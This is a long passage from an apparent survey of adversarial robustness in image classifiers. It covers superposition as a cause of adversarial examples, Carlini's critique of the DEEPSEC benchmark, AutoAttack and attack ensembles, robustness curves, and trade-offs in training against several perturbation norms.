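In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. Suppose one feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. A natural image activates only a few of the 50, so the interference is negligible. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.1, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, changes the reading of the first feature by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

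*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. The paper's toy networks had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could neither directly measure nor change superposition in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features at a time. It reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained models more accurately than those of normally trained models, and they interpreted this as a sign of less superposition.

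Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the same prediction with a different measure and got mixed results. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses by measuring how evenly activity spreads across an autoencoder's features. Adversarial training as much as doubled that number on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Both papers use autoencoders to measure superposition indirectly, and they used different datasets, so neither settles what happens in real networks. But by this measure, a network can evidently become more robust without storing fewer features.

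The best evidence for a narrower claim, that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a revised version of the interference paper discussed under transfer. In their toy classifier, superposition disappeared when the inner layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. With two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted well how a perturbation would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial examples.

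Superposition can produce either shared patterns or network-specific faults, so it also doesn't settle which kind a perturbation contains. The transfer rates between the toy models showed that the outcome depends on whether the data force every network to arrange its features in the same way.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric account instead. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, those that a standard network confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while natural images of a class varied in about 20 or fewer. A region that extends across nearly all dimensions of image space lies close to every image, so a small perturbation can reach it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. Part of that relationship may come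 from the method, which starts from random noise and changes it only until the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the resulting images keep most of the noise's dimensions, so the measured dimension partly reflects how easily the network's answer changes.

### What follows for the attack families

A minimum-norm attack stops at the nearest boundary it can find, and on a standard network the smallest successful perturbations were network-specific more often than larger ones. Minimum-norm attacks may therefore find more network-specific faults than fixed-budget attacks. Consistent with this, Carlini and Wagner's average ℓ2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.17, while Crawford and colleagues needed 0.38 on average when the gradients came from retrained copies. But these figures come from different networks and attacks, and Crawford and colleagues varied only the strength of PGD and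 did not compare attack families.

Another, simpler possibility is that the small perturbations contain a faint version of a shared pattern. This may be enough to push an input just over the attacked network's boundary but leave the copies, whose boundaries lie slightly further away, almost as confident as before. The measure would then be close to zero even though the pattern is not specific to one network. Minimal perturbations transferred much better after Szegedy and colleagues enlarged them, which suggests that some of them do contain shared patterns.

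Only theoretical results exist for the perturbations that influential-feature attacks produce. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* concludes that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough class features for a new network to learn from, but it assumes a network with one hidden layer and mutually orthogonal training examples.

A direct test would run PGD and several minimum-norm attacks on the same networks and images, with the same targets and norm, and apply the ensemble measure to the results. It would have to separate the effect of the attack from that of perturbation size. For each image, the experimenter could give PGD a budget just above the distance that the minimum-norm attack found, and could also enlarge the minimum-norm perturbations to PGD's usual size. If the two families still differed at equal size, the search method would matter;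 otherwise, size alone would explain the difference. Retraining on each set of perturbations would then show whether a low score reflects a real fault or only a faint pattern.

Training with SAM would further test whether minimum-norm attacks mostly find network-specific faults. If they do, the distances these attacks find should increase noticeably, even though SAM barely changes robust accuracy at 8/255.

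## Why one attack algorithm is not enough

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at one input, because anyone can run the perturbed image through the model and check the output. A failed attack proves much less, because either no perturbation within the budget works or the attack missed one that does.

Suppose a test runs two attacks on ten correctly classified images, with the same norm and budget. Attack A breaks images 1 to 6, and attack B breaks images 5 to 8, so robust accuracy is 40% under A and 60% under B. An attacker can run both on every image and keep whichever perturbation works, which leaves only images 9 and 10 unbroken. The model's true robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 20%, compared with the 50% average of the two results.

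The 20% is the worst case per input, which counts an input as robust only if every attack in the test fails on it. It is lower than the result for A alone because B breaks images 7 and 8, which A misses. Adding a third attack that breaks nothing would raise the average to 67% without any change to the model, but the worst case would stay at 20%.

### The dispute over DEEPSEC

In 2019, Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences under uniform conditions. It covered 16 attacks and 13 defences, according to *AttackBench*, and summarised each defence by its average result across the attacks.

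Carlini's *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (2019) objected that security requires a worst-case analysis. On CIFAR-10, a defence called NAT had the platform's highest average score, although attacks run directly on the defences had already shown that NAT was less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' PGD training under every measure of distortion.

DEEPSEC's averages also mixed norms. A score of 60% meant that attacks failed 60% of the time if the attacker picked a norm at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%) and then a random attack for that norm, which no attacker would do.

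DEEPSEC's other main problem was that it computed its perturbations on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones. Switching to the worst case would not have fixed this. Carlini accepts that such a transfer test might be of some interest, but DEEPSEC presented it as a white-box evaluation. It also replayed only the perturbations that had fooled the undefended model, which distorted the comparison between attacks. Against PGD training, a one-step attack called LLC succeeded 39% of the time and its iterated version, ILLC, succeeded 16.3% of the time. But LLC's rate came from 134 images and ILLC's from 1,000, so LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

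Faulty code also distorted DEEPSEC's results. On MNIST, DEEPSEC reported that FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the reported differences between attacks could be noise. In one table, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 did worse than one with 0.2. A working attack can't do worse with a larger budget, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

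NAT's lead over PGD training may therefore have had several causes. DEEPSEC's version of PGD training used a smaller network than the original, stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83, and mixed in unperturbed images. Carlini's objection to averaging is still his most important, because it would hold even if all the code were correct. He recommended reading the disputed tables only as evidence about transfer.

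### AutoAttack

In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and reports the worst case per input. Each attack makes up for a weakness in the others:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes a single run of 100 steps. Large logits can make its gradient vanish, but it was the strongest of the four attacks on defences that use randomness.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss makes nine runs, one for each of the nine most likely wrong classes. It still works on models with very large logits.
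- Targeted FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also makes nine runs. It has no step size to get wrong, and it often works on models with gradient masking.
- The Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradient at all.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs only the model's scores. At each step, the attack picks a random square of the image, changes the pixels there by about as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the scores move towards a wrong answer.

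To see why this helps, suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the model classifies the image. Pixels at 0.44 and 0.4401 both become 0.4, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The Square Attack changes the pixel by a larger step, such as 0.03. The new value, 0.47, rounds to 0.5, which changes the model's scores.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. The table shows robust accuracy for four of them, each labelled with the names of the researchers who proposed the defence.

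| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Wang and Zhang (CIFAR-10) | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Xiao and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues (MNIST) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

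FAB found no adversarial examples against Xiao and colleagues' defence, leaving the model's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images. On Chan and colleagues' defence, the Square Attack did badly, while both versions of Auto-PGD almost completely succeeded. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable single attack, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four. At their worst, FAB trailed the best attack by 59 points, the Square Attack by about 70 and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy by 89.

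Combining the attacks image by image lowered accuracy much less than picking the right attack did. On the 25 CIFAR-10 defences tested at 8/255, worst-case accuracy was at most 2.2 points below the accuracy under the best single attack, and for 14 defences the gap was 0.1 points or less. Unlike A and B in the ten-image example, the attacks mostly broke the same images when they worked. AutoAttack's main benefit is that the tester doesn't need to know in advance which attack will fail.

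AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from PGD with 180 restarts.

AutoAttack became the standard test. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to rank more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

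### Robustness curves

AutoAttack reports robust accuracy at one budget, while a robustness curve shows it at every budget. The curve is easy to draw from the distances that minimum-norm attacks return, because robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε.

Suppose attacks C and D find these distances for three correctly classified images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
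|---|---|---|---|
| Attack C | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Attack D | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Two of C's three distances are above a budget of 2.5, so robust accuracy under C is 67% at that budget. It is also 67% under D. But if we take the smaller distance for each image, only the third image's distance is still above 2.5, and robust accuracy is 33%. The bottom row therefore gives the worst case for each image at every budget.

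*AttackBench* scores an attack on its whole curve by comparing the area under it with the area under the best curve that all the tested attacks produce together. This score is called optimality. In the example, the best curve reaches zero at a budget of 4. The combined distances are 3, 2 and 0 below 4, a total of 5. C's distances are 3, 1 and 0 below 4, a total of 4, so its optimality is 4/5, or 80%. D's are 1, 2 and 0 below 4, a total of 3, so its optimality is 60%. An attack that finds nothing below a distance of 4 scores zero.

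This score depends on which attacks are compared. Adding an attack that finds shorter perturbations lowers C's optimality, even though C still returns the same distances.

### Is there a single best attack?

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (USENIX Security 2023), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues looked for one by taking known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. They used four losses, three ways of weighting the input values (including no weighting), three norms and four optimisers. Each attack could also start from a random point or not, and could use the Carlini–Wagner tanh formula to keep pixels in range or not. These choices give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

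None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget. On MNIST, the best ℓ0 attack needed 41% less budget than JSMA to bring accuracy below 1%. DeepFool and FAB removed most of the model's accuracy with very small perturbations but never brought it below 1%, so comparing attacks only by the budget they need to reach that level would rank both as complete failures.

The rankings also depended heavily on the data and the model. Under ℓ∞, attacks that did well on MNIST also did well on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size, and rankings carried over between two sets of network traffic. CIFAR-10 rankings didn't carry over to any of the other six datasets. Adversarial training could reorder the attacks almost completely. On MNIST under ℓ2, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 on an adversarially trained one.

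Sheatsley and colleagues compared every attack with their Pareto Ensemble Attack, which uses the strongest single attack at each budget. This is a weaker standard than taking the worst case for each input. In the ten-image example, it would use attack A and give an accuracy of 40% instead of 20%.

*AttackBench*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, used the stricter standard and limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. One network for each dataset had no defence.

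The leading attack again depended on the norm. On CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored 98.4% under ℓ0, PDPGD 93.2% under ℓ1, DDN 92.9% under ℓ2 and targeted Auto-PGD 97.6% under ℓ∞. The leaders on ImageNet were the same except under ℓ1, where Auto-PGD narrowly beat PDPGD. No attack reached 100%, so even the leading attacks missed some shorter perturbations that others found.

Nearly all of the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size, and none of them use a fixed step size.

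### One attack in several libraries

*AttackBench* measured Auto-PGD's optimality under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 at 90.9% with the original code and 26% with ART, a public attack library. The difference came from the default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. With five starts at each budget tested, ART's version used up its 2,000 passes before reaching the smaller budgets.

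ART's version fooled the networks on 98.8% of images, but with much larger perturbations than necessary, so the 26% doesn't mean that it finds few adversarial examples. In an ordinary test at one perturbation budget with no limit on computation, extra starts should make the attack stronger.

An attack's original code isn't always better than another library's version either. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used DLR loss.

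Some of the problems were bugs. For example, the original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start. Cinà and colleagues advise testers to check an implementation carefully before relying on it. After finding the errors in DEEPSEC, Carlini recommended doing this by comparing a new implementation's results with those of an existing one.

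### Choosing the attacks by search

Croce and Hein picked AutoAttack's four attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* used the same attacks as building blocks but let an algorithm choose the combination, still for a single perturbation budget. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this automated selection to whole robustness curves.

They collected 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They used 17 to choose the attacks and the other 13 only to test the result. The pool contained seven minimum-norm algorithms. Most could restart from five random points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

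The search starts with no attacks and repeatedly allocates queries to the attack that would add the most optimality per query. Suppose 100 queries for one attack would raise average optimality by 1 point, and 1,000 queries for another would raise it by 4. The search selects the first, because it gains 0.01 points per query instead of 0.004. It then recalculates all the gains, since an attack adds less once another has found the same perturbations.

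Scionis and colleagues saved the resulting combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ0, the 4,000-query combination runs σ-zero for 3,200 queries, PDPGD for 600 and FMN for 200. Each larger combination extends the next smaller one.

The combinations worked about as well on new models as on the 17 used to choose them, with average optimality differing by less than 0.4 points. The table compares the 12,000-query versions with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. It shows the number of models on which each combination did at least as well as AutoAttack, and how much lower its robust accuracy was on average.

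| Norm | At AutoAttack's usual budget | Average advantage there | Over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points | 10 of 13 |

AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Under ℓ∞, the two methods' optimality scores usually differed by less than half a point, so this approximation could have determined which method scored higher in some comparisons. The combinations' advantage under ℓ2 is more convincing because they also did better at the usual budget, where AutoAttack needed no approximation.

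AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version to compare with. For ℓ0, the 12,000-query combination scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the test models, but only relative to the best perturbations in the same pool.

### Rankings that change with the budget

The robustness curves of two models can cross, so the model that is more robust at one budget may be less robust at another. Scionis and colleagues found an example among the CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2. At the usual budget of 0.5, a model by Wang and colleagues had 70.3% robust accuracy and one by Maini and colleagues had 58.9%, but at larger budgets the Maini model was more robust.

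When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Some of this movement probably means little. Every model is close to its clean accuracy at very small budgets and close to zero accuracy at very large ones, so tiny differences can change the order.

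To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's whole curve by the area for an imaginary best model. For every image, this imaginary model has the largest distance that any of the real models achieved. Under ℓ2, Maini and colleagues' model scored 60.4% and Wang and colleagues' scored 59.5%, even though Maini and colleagues' model was 11 points behind at the usual budget.

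The second ranking is not definitive, because the area gives every budget equal weight, up to the point where even the imaginary model fails on every image. Some of those budgets may be too large to matter. Carlini raised a similar objection to DEEPSEC, which used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5 and more. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, which no classifier should be expected to recognise. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show where on the curve a model is strong, and advise users to look at the budgets that matter for their purpose.

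### What a pool of attacks can miss

A set of attacks, however large, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because another attack could break more images. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed, and most defences have no useful lower bound. Croce and Hein's tests included an MNIST network trained to make such proofs possible. AutoAttack left it with 93.96% accuracy, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so no future attack at that budget can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points.

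A combination that scores 99% for optimality has found nearly everything its pool can find, but the pool may be missing a whole type of attack. Every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool follows gradients, for example, and an attack that doesn't can be stronger. Against Xiao and colleagues' defence, the best gradient attack in AutoAttack left 32.34% accuracy, while the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 20.44%. Gradient-free attacks could be added to the pool, since the method needs only a distance for each image, but the query count would have to be redefined to cover them.

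Even a varied pool of attacks may not suit an unusual defence. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, based on a study of how that defence works. Athalye and colleagues' 2018 attacks were adaptive.

Croce and Hein had to adapt their AutoAttack for some defences that behave randomly. In three of nine tests, they averaged each gradient over 20 passes through the model and made the Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. They left out FAB because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a slight random change in the model can undo them. The randomness had little effect in the other six tests, so they used the ordinary versions of the attacks. In all nine tests, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in seven of them. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test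 for new defences, not the ultimate attack.

Software can do part of the adapting. Sheatsley and colleagues describe Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches for a suitable combination of attack, loss and restarts for each new defence. But it searches only among existing components, so if a defence contains a new kind of step that blocks gradients, somebody may still have to work out how to get around it.

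## Why robustness to one perturbation type does not carry over

A second linear classifier has weights (2, 2, 2, 2) and a score of 2. Its absolute weights add up to 8, as do those of the classifier with weights (4, −2, 1, 1), so moving every input value by 0.25 brings either one to its decision boundary. But an attacker who can change only one value has to move it by 1 for the second classifier, compared with 0.5 for the first. A third classifier, with weights (8, 0, 0, 0), has the same ℓ∞ threshold, but changing a single value by 0.25 is enough to bring it to the boundary.

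| Weights | ℓ∞ threshold | ℓ2 threshold | Single-value threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (4, −2, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An ℓ∞ test can't distinguish these three classifiers, even with a stronger attack, because a perfect ℓ∞ attack returns 0.25 for all of them. The tester has to measure another kind of perturbation to see the difference.

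### When two kinds of robustness conflict

The first of these three classifiers is at least as robust as the others in every norm, so a defender could choose it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data, no classifier is the most robust in every norm.

In their data model, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong value and d weak ones. The strong value equals the label with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise. Each weak value is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

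Suppose p₀ is 95%, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. Two simple classifiers have opposite weaknesses:

- One classifier reads only the strong value and is right 95% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 can move that value from 1 to 0.96, which changes nothing. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can move it from 1 to −1, which flips every correct answer.
- The other classifier adds up the weak values. The sum averages 200 times the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. The ℓ1 attack can move the sum by only 2, which leaves 97.6% accuracy. The ℓ∞ attack can move it by 400, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

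By the theorem, any classifier's accuracies under an ℓ∞ attack with budget 2η and an ℓ1 attack with budget 2 add up to at most 100%. No classifier can therefore have a better average than one that always predicts +1, which scores 50% under each attack.

The proof uses an input whose strong value points to +1 and whose weak values point to −1. An ℓ∞ attacker can produce it by reversing the weak values of a +1 input, and an ℓ1 attacker can produce it by reversing the strong value of a −1 input. Both attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, so the classifier cannot distinguish between them. If it answers +1 on 70% of these inputs, it is right 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. The same reasoning applies when the strong value points to −1 and the weak values point to +1.

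The result extends to other pairs of dual norms. Tramèr and Boneh also proved a similar result for rotations and small shifts, which they model as moving the strong value to one of N positions among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore those positions and rely on the remaining weak values, but then an ℓ∞ attack works. If it relies on the strong value, the attacker can hide that value by moving it. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

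The theorem applies to any classifier, but only for particular data and budgets. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.5, for example, the attacker couldn't change the sign of the strong value, so the classifier that reads only this value would keep 95% accuracy under both attacks. The conflict would also disappear if the data had 100 independent strong values instead of one. An ℓ1 budget of 2 could reverse at most two of them, so a majority vote would resist both attacks. An object in a photograph usually covers many pixels, so real images may contain more evidence of this kind. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data, but they suggest that current models are vulnerable because these models learn superficial patterns with similar properties.

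### Accuracy across norms

Scionis and colleagues produced their robustness curves by attacking every model in several norms, regardless of which norm its developers had trained it on. The table gives robust accuracy for six CIFAR-10 models under the 12,000-query attack combinations.

| Perturbations used in training | ℓ1 budget of 12 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
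| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |

The first four models differ in more than their training perturbations, so the two ResNet-18 networks, which come from the same researchers, make a cleaner comparison. The ℓ∞-trained network is 13 points better than the other under ℓ∞ and 39 points worse under ℓ1. The ℓ0-trained model has almost no robustness in these three norms, but it ranked first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ0.

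Much of the pattern follows from how an attacker can distribute each budget. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 changes each of the 3,072 values by 2.3/255, well below the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. ℓ∞ training should therefore help against such changes. An ℓ1 budget of 12, spread evenly, changes each value by only 1/255, so an attacker facing an ℓ∞-trained model does better to concentrate it on a few values. It can move 12 values across the entire brightness range, and ℓ∞ training never includes changes that large. ℓ0 training has the opposite gap because it never includes faint changes to the whole image.

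The attacks in different columns are not equally severe. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 and a total change of 96, far above the other two budgets. But the ℓ2 budget allows one value to move by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. None of the three budgets includes all the perturbations that another allows, so no conversion factor makes them equivalent. The fall from 66.7% to 7.8% in the first row would be smaller with an ℓ1 budget of 6. Comparing models within a column avoids this problem.

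Some robustness does carry over. All ten ImageNet models in the study were trained for ℓ∞ robustness, and three of them ranked near the top in all four norms. But accuracy under an ℓ1 budget of 40 ranged from 1.9% to 40.7% across the ten. Two other models had almost the same accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, 45.3% and 46.1%, but 8.1% and 36.1% under ℓ1. As with the three linear classifiers, the difference between these two only shows up when a second norm is tested.

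Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports a much smaller loss across norms, but the figure is too unreliable to use. The abstract gives 23.5 percentage points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness. In the results, that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 is the mean drop from ℓ∞ accuracy to accuracy in the worst norm, over ten CIFAR-10 models. The ℓ∞ accuracies come from the RobustBench leaderboard. The only ℓ1 attack was EAD, an ℓ1 relative of Carlini–Wagner, and Talluri lists four ℓ1 budgets from 1 to 10 without saying which the mean uses. In Scionis and colleagues' results, 11 of the 12 ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracy 36 to 59 points lower in ℓ1 than in ℓ∞. The twelfth had no robust accuracy in either norm.

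### Training on several perturbation types

The obvious remedy is to include several perturbation types in adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two strategies that run every attack on every training image. The "maximum" strategy trains only on the perturbed image with the highest loss, while the "average" strategy trains on all of them. If an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss on an image to 0.9 and an ℓ1 attack raises it to 2.1, the maximum strategy uses only the ℓ1 image and the average strategy minimises the mean loss, 1.5. The maximum strategy corresponds to an attacker who picks the most effective perturbation type for each input.

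They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2,000/255, or about 7.8. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands both types of perturbation.

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Average of both | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Maximum of both | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

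If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could match both specialised networks and reach 66.2% in the last column. The best combined network fell about five points short, a real loss but far smaller than the one in the theorem. In the toy data, accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%. On CIFAR-10 they add up to 128%, so the images must contain a good deal of information that still identifies the class under both attacks.

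The combined networks also classified every training image correctly, so they did worse only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features robust to both attacks.

#### A harder case on MNIST

The same approach did worse on MNIST, even though it is a simpler dataset. Networks trained separately against each perturbation type reached 91.1% accuracy under ℓ∞, 78.5% under ℓ1 and 71.8% under ℓ2. A network trained on the maximum loss across all three withstood every attack on only 52.4% of images.

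Part of the cause was gradient masking. In the ℓ∞-trained network, the first layer contained units that output zero until a pixel's brightness passes 0.3, which was also the ℓ∞ budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attacker can't raise a black pixel above 0.3, so these units stay off. An ℓ2 budget of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, which switches the units on. But their gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it doesn't show which pixels a gradient attack should change.

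Under ℓ2, this network kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but only 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predictions. A tester who reran only PGD under ℓ2 would have concluded that robustness carried over. Across all the ℓ1 attacks, the network's accuracy was 12.1%, slightly below the 12.4% of a network with no defence.

The networks trained on all three perturbation types also used these thresholds. The thresholds masked the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks follow, so training lowered the loss without making the networks robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations.

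#### Cost

Both strategies need a separate attack for every perturbation type. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used 10 attack steps for ℓ∞ and 20 for ℓ1, so training on both took three times as many attack steps as training on ℓ∞ alone. The standard steepest step under ℓ1 changes only one input value, so they designed SLIDE, an ℓ1 attack that changes a chosen percentage of the values at each step, selecting those with the largest gradients.

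*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced multi steepest descent, which combines the attacks instead of running them one after another. At each step, it computes one candidate move per norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The next step starts from that point, so the search can switch between norms. The defender gets one strong perturbation from a single run but must still compute a candidate for every norm at every step.

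Training against only one perturbation type at a time takes less computation. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a version that draws one norm at random for each small batch of images. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, warn that random draws can repeat the same type several times and push the network's parameters away from a region where it resists the other types.

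They derive a limit on how far the parameters can safely move while training on one attack. To a good approximation, the average loss over two attacks doesn't rise if the move is shorter than

2 · g · cos ψ / λ

Here g is the length of the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the attack in use, and λ is the largest curvature of the average loss. With g = 1 and λ = 10, the limit is 0.1 when cos ψ is 0.5, but only 0.02 when cos ψ is 0.1. The more the two attacks' gradients differ in direction, the sooner training on one of them does harm.

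Wang and colleagues' own method also uses one attack per step but chooses it with a bandit algorithm, a standard way of dividing trials between options with uncertain rewards. The algorithm is more likely to choose an attack if training on it has recently lowered the loss on that attack or on others, or if it has been chosen only a few times. They report better overall robustness than earlier methods, with little computation.

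#### Progress since 2019

Training methods have improved only slightly since 2019. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty on correlations between a network's weights to an earlier multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 withstood ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with budgets of 12, 0.5 and 2/255 on 59.9% of images, compared with 59.1% without the penalty and 56.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 method. With budgets of 12, 1.5 and 8/255, the figures were 37.5%, 37.1% and 35.6%.

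The choice of perturbation budgets mattered much more than the choice among these three methods. The best network was least accurate under ℓ1 attacks with the smaller budgets and under ℓ2 attacks with the larger ones. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 87.1% with the smaller budgets and 74.9% with the larger ones.

Larger gains may require a different kind of model. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and chooses between them for each input. On CIFAR-100, it correctly classified 18.23% of images under attacks in all three norms, compared with 15.21% for multi steepest descent. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 39.65% and 35.84%. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that gains remain limited. New training objectives have added little, while larger models and ensembles require too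 much computation to be practical.

### Rotations, blur and other distortions

Many changes that leave an image easy to recognise are large in every norm. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white along sharp edges, a change larger than any small ℓ∞ budget.

Tramèr and Boneh tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. Their CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but only about 9% under rotations and shifts. A network trained on rotations and shifts had about 83% accuracy under those changes but 0.0% under ℓ∞ attack. Training on whichever perturbation type gave the higher loss for each image produced a network that withstood either type on 65.7% of images.

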